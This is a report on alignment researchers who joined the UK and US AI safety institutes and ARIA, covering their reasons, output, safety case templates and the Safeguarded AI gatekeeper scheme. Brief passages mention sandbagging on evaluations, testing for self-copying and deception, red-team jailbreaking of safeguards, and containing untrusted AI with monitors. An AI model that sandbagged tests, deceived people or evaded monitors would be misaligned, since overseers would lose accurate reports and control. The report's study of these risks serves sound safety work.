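# Senior alignment researchers in government AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2025

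## The institutes, the researchers and the posts they took

Between 2023 and 2025, a small number of leading AI alignment researchers took posts in new government bodies, mainly the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States. The best known were Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the UK institute, and Paul Christiano, who left the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he had founded, for the US institute. Several academics took part-time or advisory roles. Irving and Christiano both returned to independent research in 2026, so it is now possible to examine what the field lost in their absence and what the governments gained.

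### Alignment research and the people who lead it

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the problem as how to keep current and future systems safe and in line with humanity's goals and values. AI safety is a wider field that also covers criminal misuse and effects on society. AI governance concerns the laws, standards and institutions around the technology.

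The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model until it scores well on those predictions. Christiano pioneered this work while running the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. RLHF works only as well as people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they often can't judge answers such as computer programs too long for anyone to read.

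Much alignment research starts from that limit. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to judge unaided. Irving is best known for one of them, debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a weaker judge decides. Debate rests on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. ARC's researchers instead work on mechanistic estimation, which means predicting a neural network's average behaviour from its internal structure rather than by running it on many samples. Sampling can easily miss a failure that occurs once in a billion runs, and they hope an estimate derived from the structure would catch it.

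A large part of a senior researcher's job, besides writing papers, is deciding whether an approach such as debate or mechanistic estimation deserves several years of several people's work, though nobody can know this in advance. Agenda leadership here means choosing a line of research, and recruiting and guiding the people who pursue it. Christiano did this when he founded ARC in 2021, and the organisation became known for being, in a visitor's words, "unusually theoretical and abstract".

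Well-known researchers also attract others. In *AI Safety Institute*, Ian Hogarth (2024), chair of the UK institute, announced Irving's appointment and told readers who would love to work with him and three named colleagues to apply. Christiano mentors newcomers to the field through MATS, a training programme that pairs them with established researchers. MATS's *Paul Christiano* page lists subjects ranging from evaluations and the monitoring of AI systems to formal theory.

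The case for worrying about a few departures is clearest within a single organisation. The Alignment Research Center lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, so one departure removes a fifth of its research staff. If the founder leaves, the group also loses the person who chose its problems. The damage to the field may be smaller. Colleagues can continue the agenda, sometimes in a better direction, and a vacancy at the top gives someone else the chance to lead. A researcher who stayed at a company might also have spent the same two years on work that the company never published. The size of the loss depends on what would have happened if the person had not moved, which nobody can observe.

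### What the two governments set up

The British body came first. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, as Computer Weekly reported, and Hogarth became its chair in June. He found only one researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Rajkumar had paused a PhD to join. The body took the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. It described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risk at the frontier, and argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would end up assessing their own models (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

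Hogarth tracked progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was three in June 2023, more than 50 by September, 150 by the end of October and 168 in January 2024. The measure is crude, since it counts eight beginners with a year each the same as one person with eight years, and it doesn't reflect anyone's ability to lead. But it shows how little experience the government started with, and why a single senior recruit seemed so valuable.

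The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The launch renamed the Taskforce and put it "on a permanent footing", according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Institute* overview. The government renamed it again on 14 February 2025, to the AI Security Institute, and kept the abbreviation AISI.

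Most of the early work was evaluation: structured tests of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release. Hogarth set out four subjects for the tests:

- misuse, beginning with chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks;
- effects on individuals and society;
- autonomous systems, including whether a model could copy itself or deceive people;
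- safeguards, and whether an attacker could get around them.

The institute could do this because the companies let it. Nine leading developers agreed at Bletchley, by Hogarth's count, to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The Independent noted at the time that the agreement was voluntary, and that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, thought binding requirements would probably have to follow. The institute was never a regulator. techUK (2024), a trade association, told its members to read the evaluations as early warnings, not stamps of approval, because developers still decided whether to release their systems. The institute therefore had to persuade developers, which is easier when their engineers already respect the people running the tests.

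The US institute had much the same powers and less money, and developers shared information with it voluntarily. The Biden administration created it in late 2023, after the president's executive order on AI, and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. The administration named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director in February 2024 and Christiano as its head of AI safety that April.

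The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Within two weeks Reuters called the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Its agreements with developers remain voluntary, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page emphasises "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and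 biological or chemical weapons. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Neither institute began as a place for alignment research, so Christiano and Irving both changed the kind of work they did when they joined. The Commerce Department gave Christiano the job of designing and running tests of frontier models, with a focus on capabilities that matter for national security, and of advising on how to reduce the risks. In Britain, Hogarth promised in February 2024 that "foundational" safety research would follow in the coming months. According to Irving's *Why I joined AISI*, evaluations were still most of the technical work when he started that April. He turned mainly to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated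 use.

### Who counts, and where they went

In this report, a senior alignment researcher is someone who, before taking a government post between 2023 and 2025, had led a technical research team, chosen its direction, and made alignment one of its main subjects. This excludes many capable people whom the institutes recruited but who had not been leading alignment research.

Irving, Christiano and David Krueger clearly meet this standard. Irving had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI before he founded ARC. Krueger led a group at the University of Cambridge that worked on deep learning and alignment. David Dalrymple's case is less clear. He had his own alignment agenda, built on mathematical guarantees of safety, but the money to bring other people into it came with his government post at the Advanced Research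 and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA is a British public body that funds ambitious research and is separate from the UK institute.

Yarin Gal, Christopher Summerfield and Yoshua Bengio had all led research groups, but they were known for machine learning, cognitive neuroscience and deep learning respectively, so they fall outside a strict definition of senior alignment researchers. The table includes them because each took a prominent part in government work on AI safety while keeping a university post, which makes them a useful comparison with the two men who gave up their jobs.

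| Name | Previous post | Government post | Start | End | Full-time or part-time | Position now, or when last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of ARC | Head of AI Safety and technical lead, US institute | April 2024 | 2026; remains an adviser | Full-time, then part-time | Executive director, ARC; board member, OpenAI Foundation |
| Geoffrey Irving | Leader of the Scalable Alignment Team, Google DeepMind | Research Director, then Chief Scientist, UK institute | April 2024 | 2026; agreed to stay on as an adviser | Full-time | Cofounder and chief scientist, Resolution |
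| David Krueger | Assistant professor, Cambridge | Consultant on the research programme, UK Taskforce | Announced September 2023 | By February 2024, after six months | Consultative | Academic work and advocacy (February 2024) |
| David Dalrymple | Research fellow, Oxford | Programme director, ARIA | 2023 | In post in 2025 | Main post | Programme director, ARIA (2025) |
| Yarin Gal | Associate professor, Oxford | Research Director, UK institute | Announced September 2023 | In post in May 2024 | Part-time, alongside Oxford | Research Director and associate professor (May 2024) |
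| Christopher Summerfield | Professor, Oxford | Research Director, UK institute | Announced February 2024 | In post in May 2024 | Alongside Oxford | Research Director and professor (May 2024) |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Montréal; scientific director, Mila | Adviser to the UK Taskforce; chair, International AI Safety Report | September 2023 | Chair in late 2025 | Part-time | Université de Montréal, Mila and LawZero (late 2025) |

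Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started his government work about four months later, in April 2024, as he explains in *Reflections on AISI*. Hogarth had announced his appointment on 5 February. Christiano began government work before he left ARC, as he was on the UK Taskforce's advisory board by September 2023. NIST's staff page *Paul Christiano* (2024) dates from 17 April 2024, and his duties at NIST were the ones Commerce had announced.

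Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is a nonprofit that took in several of his colleagues from the UK institute, according to its founding announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. Christiano's main job is again independent research, running ARC, but he still advises the US centre. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. The foundation states that in his government advisory role he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

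The criterion leaves out two people who ran much of the work. Jade Leung, an expert in safety protocols and the governance of AI, joined the UK institute from OpenAI and became its chief technology officer. Kelly, the first director of the US institute, came from economic policy in the White House. Neither left an alignment research group, so their moves did not take staff away from alignment research. The same is true of Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, whom Hogarth announced as a research director in October 2023 and who had stepped back by the following February.

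For each person in the table, there are four things to look for. The most visible is research output, meaning the papers and results that the researcher and their old group produced before, during and after the move. Paper counts are an incomplete measure, since a theoretical result can take years and may appear after its author has changed jobs. Mentorship is harder to trace, because students who never found a supervisor leave no record, and those who found a different one may have lost nothing. Agenda leadership shows in whether the line of research grew, stalled or changed direction, and in who stayed to work on it. The effect on government consists of the tests, staff and policies that would not have existed without the researcher. Outsiders can see only part of this effect, because the UK institute keeps the details of its testing methods confidential and, by Irving's account, much of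 its influence on policy happens behind the scenes.

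## Advisory, part-time and programme posts: Krueger, Gal, Summerfield, Bengio and Dalrymple

The other five researchers in the table made smaller changes than Irving and Christiano. Four kept their university posts, and Dalrymple took a fixed-term job funding research. If governments could get much of the same expertise this way, the full departures look like a bigger sacrifice than was needed.

### The Taskforce's advisers and first recruits

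The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its advisory board had seven initial members in September 2023. Bengio and Christiano were the two AI researchers. Three members came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were a senior family doctor and Matt Clifford, the vice chair, who also chaired ARIA. Board members did not have to change jobs, and both researchers kept theirs.

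The same announcement named Gal research director and gave Krueger a smaller role, helping to plan the research programme before the November summit. *David Krueger*, a biography published by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his current chair, describes him as a former research director at the UK institute. His role may have grown after the announcement, or the biography may use the title loosely.

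It is unclear how many people worked under them at first, because the early progress reports gave years of experience instead of headcounts. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it had tripled its research capacity in seven weeks. The first headcount came in February 2024, when Hogarth set a target of growing from 23 technical researchers to between 50 and 60 by the end of the year. The department told the news site UKTN that the team had 24 researchers and would aim to triple, which would have meant about 72 (*AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*). By May the technical team had passed 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute has since grown to more than 100 technical staff.

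Hogarth evidently expected senior researchers to attract others. He called persuading leading researchers to join the Taskforce its hardest challenge, since companies offered far more money, as well as prestige and the chance to learn from colleagues. A well-known research director could help with the prestige and the learning. By Hogarth's account, one potential recruit doubted in July 2023 that the Taskforce would ever get someone like Irving, so at least one candidate was judging it by who else might work there. The institute made the same appeal in a 2024 job advert, copied by the jobs site Jobijoba, which said that applicants would work under Gal. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* also gives mentoring by leading researchers as a reason to join.

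All of this is much stronger evidence of how the institute recruited than of why people joined. The first 23 researchers were already in place when Hogarth announced the appointments of Irving and Summerfield, so the announcements cannot have attracted them. The Taskforce also had other attractions, including early access to companies' models. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth found that AI researchers had, without the Taskforce's knowledge, been urging their contacts to join.

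The clearest personal link between Gal's Oxford group and the institute is Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red teaming group, which attacks the safeguards on frontier models to find their weaknesses. He is also a PhD student under Gal, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. Davies joined Gal's group in 2024, after Gal had started in government, so Gal may have gained a student through his government post rather than brought one to the institute.

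### Krueger, Gal and Summerfield

Krueger served for the shortest time. Hogarth thanked him for "a brilliant six months", but Krueger described the job less warmly. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he had quit "pretty quickly", mainly for two reasons. The first was that the job did not let him continue his public outreach. He had initiated the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of leading AI companies signed it, but governments reacted less strongly than he had hoped. The second was that he thought the institute's technical research and safety testing were inadequate to the danger. In his view, the science of testing is immature, so tests give false assurance and will predictably fail.

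He gave this account in 2026, two years after leaving. By then he was running Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the race to superintelligence, and he cited a recent Anthropic release to support his criticism, saying the company could not properly evaluate its own models. His view of testing may have become more critical since 2024. His complaint about outreach is easier to accept, since government jobs commonly restrict campaigning. Researchers who enter government may have to stop arguing in public, a loss that counts of papers and students would miss.

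Gal stayed longer and has been more positive. His staff page lists him as research director of the AI Security Institute, a name the institute adopted in February 2025. If the page was up to date, he served for about a year and a half. According to the University of Oxford, he founded the institute's Safeguards team while he was there and now advises the institute. On the institute's careers page, he describes it as "at the centre of the action" and says he is excited by the opportunities. Such endorsements are meant to attract applicants, so this one is weak evidence about the post's drawbacks for him.

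His government work overlapped with his research. The 2024 advert for a job under him listed work on new alignment methods, some using formal languages or probability. The institute also worked with Oxford on a survey of "unlearning" (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model), according to the AI Security Institute's *Academic engagement* page.

In August 2025 Gal was senior author of a study by Oxford, the UK institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. The team filtered potentially harmful material, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, out of a model's training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and may be able to remove safeguards that its developer added at the end of training. The filtered models resisted later malicious training, according to *OPEN-SOURCE AI SAFETY* (Christ Church, Oxford, 2025).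 The collaboration would have been harder to arrange if Gal had given up either his university post or his government one.

Summerfield's college, Wadham, announced his appointment on 23 January in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024), about two weeks before Hogarth did. The AI Security Institute still lists him as a research director. He took charge of research on societal impacts, which Hogarth defined broadly to include how AI systems affect the people who talk to them and what tasks people use them for at home and at work.

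At least two teams now work in this area. The Societal Impacts team studies serious risks to society from the use of frontier models. According to a 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute, the Human Influence team studies when, why and how AI systems change people's attitudes and behaviour. Its subjects include persuasion, manipulation, advice and people's tendency to treat software as human.

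RealityTest, a Human Influence team project that the AI Security Institute released in June 2026, tests whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. The researchers based the questions on how real users probe an AI's identity in conversation, and the test covers five languages in both text and speech. This variety matters because a model might disclose that it is an AI when someone types a direct question in English, but not when a caller asks casually in another language.

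This work is useful to a government, but little of it is alignment research in the sense used here, and Summerfield's appointment did not take anyone away from that field.

### Bengio's two roles

After the Bletchley summit, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN took part in the first meeting of its advisory panel in early 2024. An interim version was published in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

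Chairing such a review could take up most of a researcher's time, but Bengio could contribute his judgement and reputation while other people did much of the administration. The UK institute provided the secretariat from the start. By the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it shared that job with Mila, Bengio's own institute in Montréal, and supplied nine of the named staff.

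Bengio's other role was at ARIA, which made him scientific director of its Safeguarded AI programme in August 2024. This was closer to his own research on an AI he called a "Cautious Scientist", which would offer strong guarantees that a system won't take harmful actions. He had already written a paper with Dalrymple and others that grouped both men's approaches under the name "Guaranteed Safe AI", according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024). His job was to advise the whole programme, with a focus on machine learning and applications.

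### Dalrymple and the gatekeeper

Dalrymple's programme set out to do something that testing cannot. A test covers the cases that someone thought to try, while a mathematical proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. The programme's original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials (ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024)). The updated plan by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the mathematical parts in more detail. For an electricity grid, they would fit together roughly like this:

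1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves, including what they are unsure about.
2. They write a specification of acceptable behaviour. It might state that a plan may raise the probability of a blackout by no more than a set amount, compared with doing nothing.
3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid and supplies a certificate, meaning evidence that the proposal meets the specification.
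4. A separate program checks the certificate, and the gatekeeper blocks any proposal that fails. While the system runs, a monitor compares the real grid with the model, and a backup controller stands ready to take over.

The scheme depends on certificates being much easier to check than to find. Engineers already use one kind, the Lyapunov function, which is a quantity like energy that keeps falling as a system runs. If they can show that one exists, they know the system will settle down. Nobody could write one by hand for a large grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI system might find one by training. The people in charge would need to trust only the small program that checked it, not the AI that found it. The idea appeals to alignment researchers because they can't yet verify the intentions of a capable AI.

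The approach's weak point is its model, because a proof about a simplified grid doesn't protect against a failure that the simplification left out. A badly chosen specification can also permit harm. Ammann accepts that the approach shifts trust to the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully. She also considers it an open question how far the approach still depends on the AI systems being aligned and reliable.

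ARIA gave the programme £59 million, more than half of what the government had first announced for the whole Taskforce. The work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, but its aims have changed considerably. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. By late 2025 every new frontier model was exceeding Dalrymple's expectations, and he thought companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway.

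Applications for that funding were about to close when Dalrymple told ARIA's CTO that he would probably select nobody. The CTO suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside, almost a third of the budget, into the tools themselves.

The political half of the plan was less successful. Dalrymple had hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement on this was less likely, and redirected the programme towards making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also attributes the change to companies having made high-risk AI openly available, when the programme was planned on the assumption that they might not.

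ARIA therefore dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as grids, though it let the first projects finish. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. A good precedent is HACMS, a US military research programme whose software, mathematically proven correct, withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Producing such proofs was slow and expensive, but AI may make it much cheaper.

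Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became its technical adviser. ARIA limits its directors' terms, usually to three years with a possible two-year extension, after which they return to their fields. Its *Term-limited by design* (2026) rejects the assumption that progress comes from continuity. The handover is only a weak test of that view, because Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began.

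Dalrymple's post let him lead a research agenda, and it gave the field teams of mathematicians and engineers on a line of work that had little chance of comparable funding elsewhere. The field will also get a set of open-source tools, which Dalrymple hopes will help people oversee long research projects run by AI. It has not got the gatekeeper in the form he first proposed. Faster AI progress and politics each overtook part of the plan, and would have done so whoever was in charge. The two parts of the programme that Bengio was to concentrate on changed the most, as ARIA cancelled the machine learning part and narrowed the applications part.

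### Students and papers

Gal left the fullest record of what happens to a research group when its leader works part-time for a government. OATML, his group at Oxford, lists 13 current PhD students, not counting associate members. Three of them joined in 2023, two in 2024, one in 2025 and five in 2026. The list omits students who have left, but most who started in 2023 or later would still be there. Gal therefore seems to have kept taking students throughout his time in government. He may have taken fewer in 2024 and 2025 because he had less time, but the dip could as easily reflect funding or chance, and the numbers are very small.

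The group also kept publishing. In June and July 2024, a few months after Gal helped set up the institute's first tests, the group released code for two prominent projects. One detects when a language model is making things up, and the other shows how models deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models. The bibliography *Yarin Gal* lists at least 216 of his papers from 2010 to 2025, including several from autumn 2025. Some papers would have appeared anyway from work already under way, so the steady arrival of new students is better evidence that the group stayed healthy.

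However, Gal's group is an imperfect guide to what Irving or Christiano could have kept. It works on machine learning in general, and its recent papers include one on forecasting landslides in Nepal. A large university group with several postdoctoral researchers can also run for a while with less of its leader's attention, but a small organisation built around one person's theoretical programme probably can't.

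Krueger is the closer comparison, since alignment was one of his Cambridge group's main subjects. He moved to the University of Montréal and Mila in 2024, soon after leaving the institute, and continued his research. The bibliography *David Krueger* lists at least 90 papers from 2015 to 2025, including four from July to September 2025. One deals with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards. Krueger continued supervising students after his six months in government and stepped back almost two years later, while running Evitable. He is on leave from his university for 2026 and is not accepting new students.

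## Geoffrey Irving's move from Google DeepMind to the UK institute

Irving led a team at Google DeepMind. Unlike Gal, he had to give up his old job to join the UK institute, because the institute was about to test his employer's models.

Irving's biography on the website of LawZero, Bengio's research nonprofit, lists a Stanford doctorate in computer science, work on computational physics and geometry at Pixar and Weta Digital, and screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *Up*. He later helped lead a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks. At OpenAI, he led the Reflection Team and proposed debate in 2018 with Christiano and a third researcher. His Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind worked on the safety of language models and the longer-term safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

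At DeepMind, Irving had close access to frontier models, the computing power for large experiments and a team to run them. According to *Reflections on AISI*, when he left he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy.

### His reasons for leaving

Irving explained the decision during his first year in government. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is advancing faster than the research needed to make it safe. Every existing safety method still has theoretical or experimental problems to overcome before anyone can rely on it, and researchers have known about many of these problems for years.
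2. The methods may well work if people have enough time to develop them, but market forces push companies to put speed ahead of caution. Governments can help developers and society to coordinate on safer decisions.
3. Coordination needs technical work close to policy. Every area of safety is short of people, but this one is especially short of senior researchers.
4. More technical researchers should therefore make the move "on the margin", although it would be bad if all of them did.

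"On the margin" is a term from economics that limits the claim to the next few people who might move. When hardly any senior researchers work in government, one more can make a big difference, but the benefit shrinks as others follow. Irving could have recommended the move in 2024 and advised against it once the institute had filled up without contradicting himself.

Irving had good reason to think that safety research was too slow. He had watched it for eight years in industry, and debate, his best-known proposal, still had only limited experimental support six years after he helped introduce it. But slow progress is also a reason to stay, since a field that has fallen behind needs its best researchers. Irving told Perrigo, who profiled him for TIME in 2024, that companies could not easily put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to. He concluded that "in the absence of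 sufficient progress, I need to work on coordination instead". This follows only if coordination can give safety researchers more time, or at least lead developers to use the time they have more carefully.

In 2024 Irving thought the institute's powers might grow, but it still can't compel companies to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but says its early access to models is under threat. Its researchers also don't receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

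The institute has been better at informing governments. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, many set up with British help. It is much harder to show that the institute's work led any developer to slow down or hold back a model, and Irving's argument depended on some effect of that kind.

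The Taskforce's early recruitment had shown that the government was short of senior technical people. Staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to join, The New York Times reported. Irving consulted many people about his decision, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. That is only weak support for the move, because he doesn't say who they were or how many of them already favoured government work. The shortage at the institute is also little evidence of what DeepMind would lose, which depended on how well his colleagues could carry on without him.

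Irving also had a more personal reason for moving. Safety research inside a company can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. RLHF, for example, made language models better at following instructions and therefore more useful as products. Irving thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but he was uncomfortable relying on that argument every day. At the institute, he was relieved to be doing work he was confident was good overall.

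Government work can still speed up AI somewhat. When the institute's red team breaks through a model's safeguards, it tells the developer, who tries to fix the weakness. Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies strengthen their systems this way, and a stronger system is presumably easier to release. This probably speeds up AI much less than a new training method would, so Irving's relief was reasonable.

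### From Seoul to chief scientist

In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to help word the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and make sure the technical details were right. These were voluntary promises by leading developers about how they would assess and manage severe risks, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Irving attended the summit as part of the British delegation.

Technical wording matters in such a document because a vague promise is easy to keep. If a company promises to stay below some level of risk, someone has to define that level and be able to measure the risk. Governments hadn't settled that question by the end of the summit. In a separate statement, ministers from Britain and other countries agreed to develop thresholds together, and they were still working on them when the institute published its first safety case template that November.

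Outsiders can't tell which phrases Irving changed, or whether another adviser would have caught the same problems. The commitments became part of the background to his research. *Safety Cases*, which he co-wrote with Hilton, Buhl and others, argues that safety cases can help developers meet the commitments. More than 11 developers had published safety frameworks by the time Buhl, Hilton and colleagues proposed, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, using safety cases to put such plans into action. Anthropic had published its framework the year before the summit, so the summit did not prompt all of them.

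Irving's job became much broader over the next two years. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, and the other 20% covered everything from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. By 2026, he gave about 20% of his advice on alignment and spread the rest across most of the institute's research teams, concentrating on catastrophic risks. These are his own rough estimates, but other evidence fits them. For example, one AI Security Institute job advert names him as adviser to a new team that would model how AI agents could cause harm and look for practical measures the government could take.

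He also became responsible for developing other researchers. In an advert reproduced on Tech Nation's *Research Director* page, the institute told applicants that they would work with Irving and Leung to shape its strategy, set research standards and develop its technical staff. Irving therefore probably influenced more researchers than he had when he led one team at DeepMind. Most of them, however, worked on subjects other than alignment, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the safeguards on current models, so the alignment field may still have lost a mentor.

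### How a safety case works

Irving's first big project was the safety case team, which he helped to start shortly after he joined. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers now use them for aircraft, railways and medical systems, among other things. These engineers begin a safety case document when they start developing a system and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

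In a safety case, the developer has to explain why test results mean that a system is safe, whereas a list of results leaves readers to work that out. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make. The system might be unable to cause a catastrophe, or strong safeguards might prevent it. It might be capable of great harm but trustworthy enough not to cause it. For much more powerful systems, developers might have to rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

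The institute's first worked example used the simplest of these arguments, inability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, showed how a developer could argue that a model wasn't good enough at hacking to be dangerous. Irving was one of the authors, and the institute wrote the paper with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The main part of the argument has four steps:

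1. The developer claims that releasing the model would create no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It lists the easiest ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm. For instance, the model might help someone without expertise to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
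3. It chooses test tasks that stand in for each scenario. These are mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data.
4. It runs the tests and compares the results with an apprentice's. If the model does no better than the apprentice, this is evidence that it couldn't raise a beginner to a higher level.

Any step could fail, so the template includes "defeaters", which are specific reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For example, the exercises might not predict real attacks well, the testers might not have drawn out everything the model could do, or the model might have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

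Tests can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for these Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to revise the case if something unexpected happens. This is less reassuring for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

The template also gives no number for the acceptable level of risk, because the tests can't support that much precision. Its main achievement was to write down an argument that developers were already making implicitly whenever they treated a model's poor test results as a sign of safety, so that critics could dispute a particular step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument based on limits for several dangerous capabilities, but doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

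The AI Security Institute expected inability arguments to become less convincing as models improved. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* advises readers to have less confidence in them as test results approach the danger thresholds. For hacking, this happened within about 18 months. By May 2026, the institute had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours, so a developer could hardly claim that these models were too weak to help a beginner.

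The next option would be to argue that safeguards prevent misuse, but the evidence for that was not very strong either. The New York Times reported that the institute's red team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours.

The institute had wanted to go well beyond this example. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* proposed that the institute become a hub for sketching the safety arguments developers would need for systems more advanced than any that existed, especially where people might lose control of them. The institute began working with two leading AI companies and with nonprofits such as Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems and other risks. One line of work examined how developers might safely contain an AI system they don't trust.

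Writing these sketches in advance was meant to show which evidence was missing, and much of it turned out to be evidence that only alignment research could supply. For instance, a developer arguing that a very capable model was trustworthy might need to show that debate or another oversight method still worked when the model knew far more than its supervisors, which nobody had done. The work on safety cases therefore led Irving back to the problem he had studied at DeepMind, and he ended his time at the institute working on alignment again.

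It is hard to say how much the programme changed what developers did. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included something like a safety case in their plans before the institute described its own, so the idea would have had some support without Irving. The institute contributed a detailed template and a government team with time to criticise the arguments. It later split the safety case team into several teams for different kinds of risk, because existing risks call for different work from those that may never appear. The institute can try to break developers' defences when they already have them and agree about the threat, but when experts disagree about whether a threat is real, researchers first have to work out what a defence would look like.

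### His change of mind

In 2023, Irving thought that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside AI companies, which had more access to frontier models and could work on a larger scale. In 2026, when he was about to leave the institute, he called this "a bad take" and partly blamed the "blinders" he had worn as an employee of an AI lab.

Irving still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need very large training runs or full access to the internals of the newest models. His mistake was to assume that this research was the important part. He argues that researchers at companies naturally concentrate on work that only they can do, and that shared culture and groupthink narrow their choices further. They might all be pursuing a few strategies that turn out not to be enough, while independent groups could try others.

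His change of mind affects how to judge the original move. In 2023 he mainly compared a company with the government and gave little weight to independent research. If that was a mistake, the relevant loss may be the group he could have founded in 2024, more than the work he would have done at DeepMind. But he might not have recognised that opportunity if he had stayed at the company. He also had a reason to speak well of independent work, since he was about to start an alignment research nonprofit when he wrote this.

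Irving called the institute his favourite job so far and wrote that his original reasons for joining the government still applied. He had seen technical research inform important policy choices, and he cited the institute's tests of Mythos as a visible example. He also thought that the range of useful things governments could do had shrunk for a while after 2024 but had recently grown enormously, which made him more optimistic about working in government.

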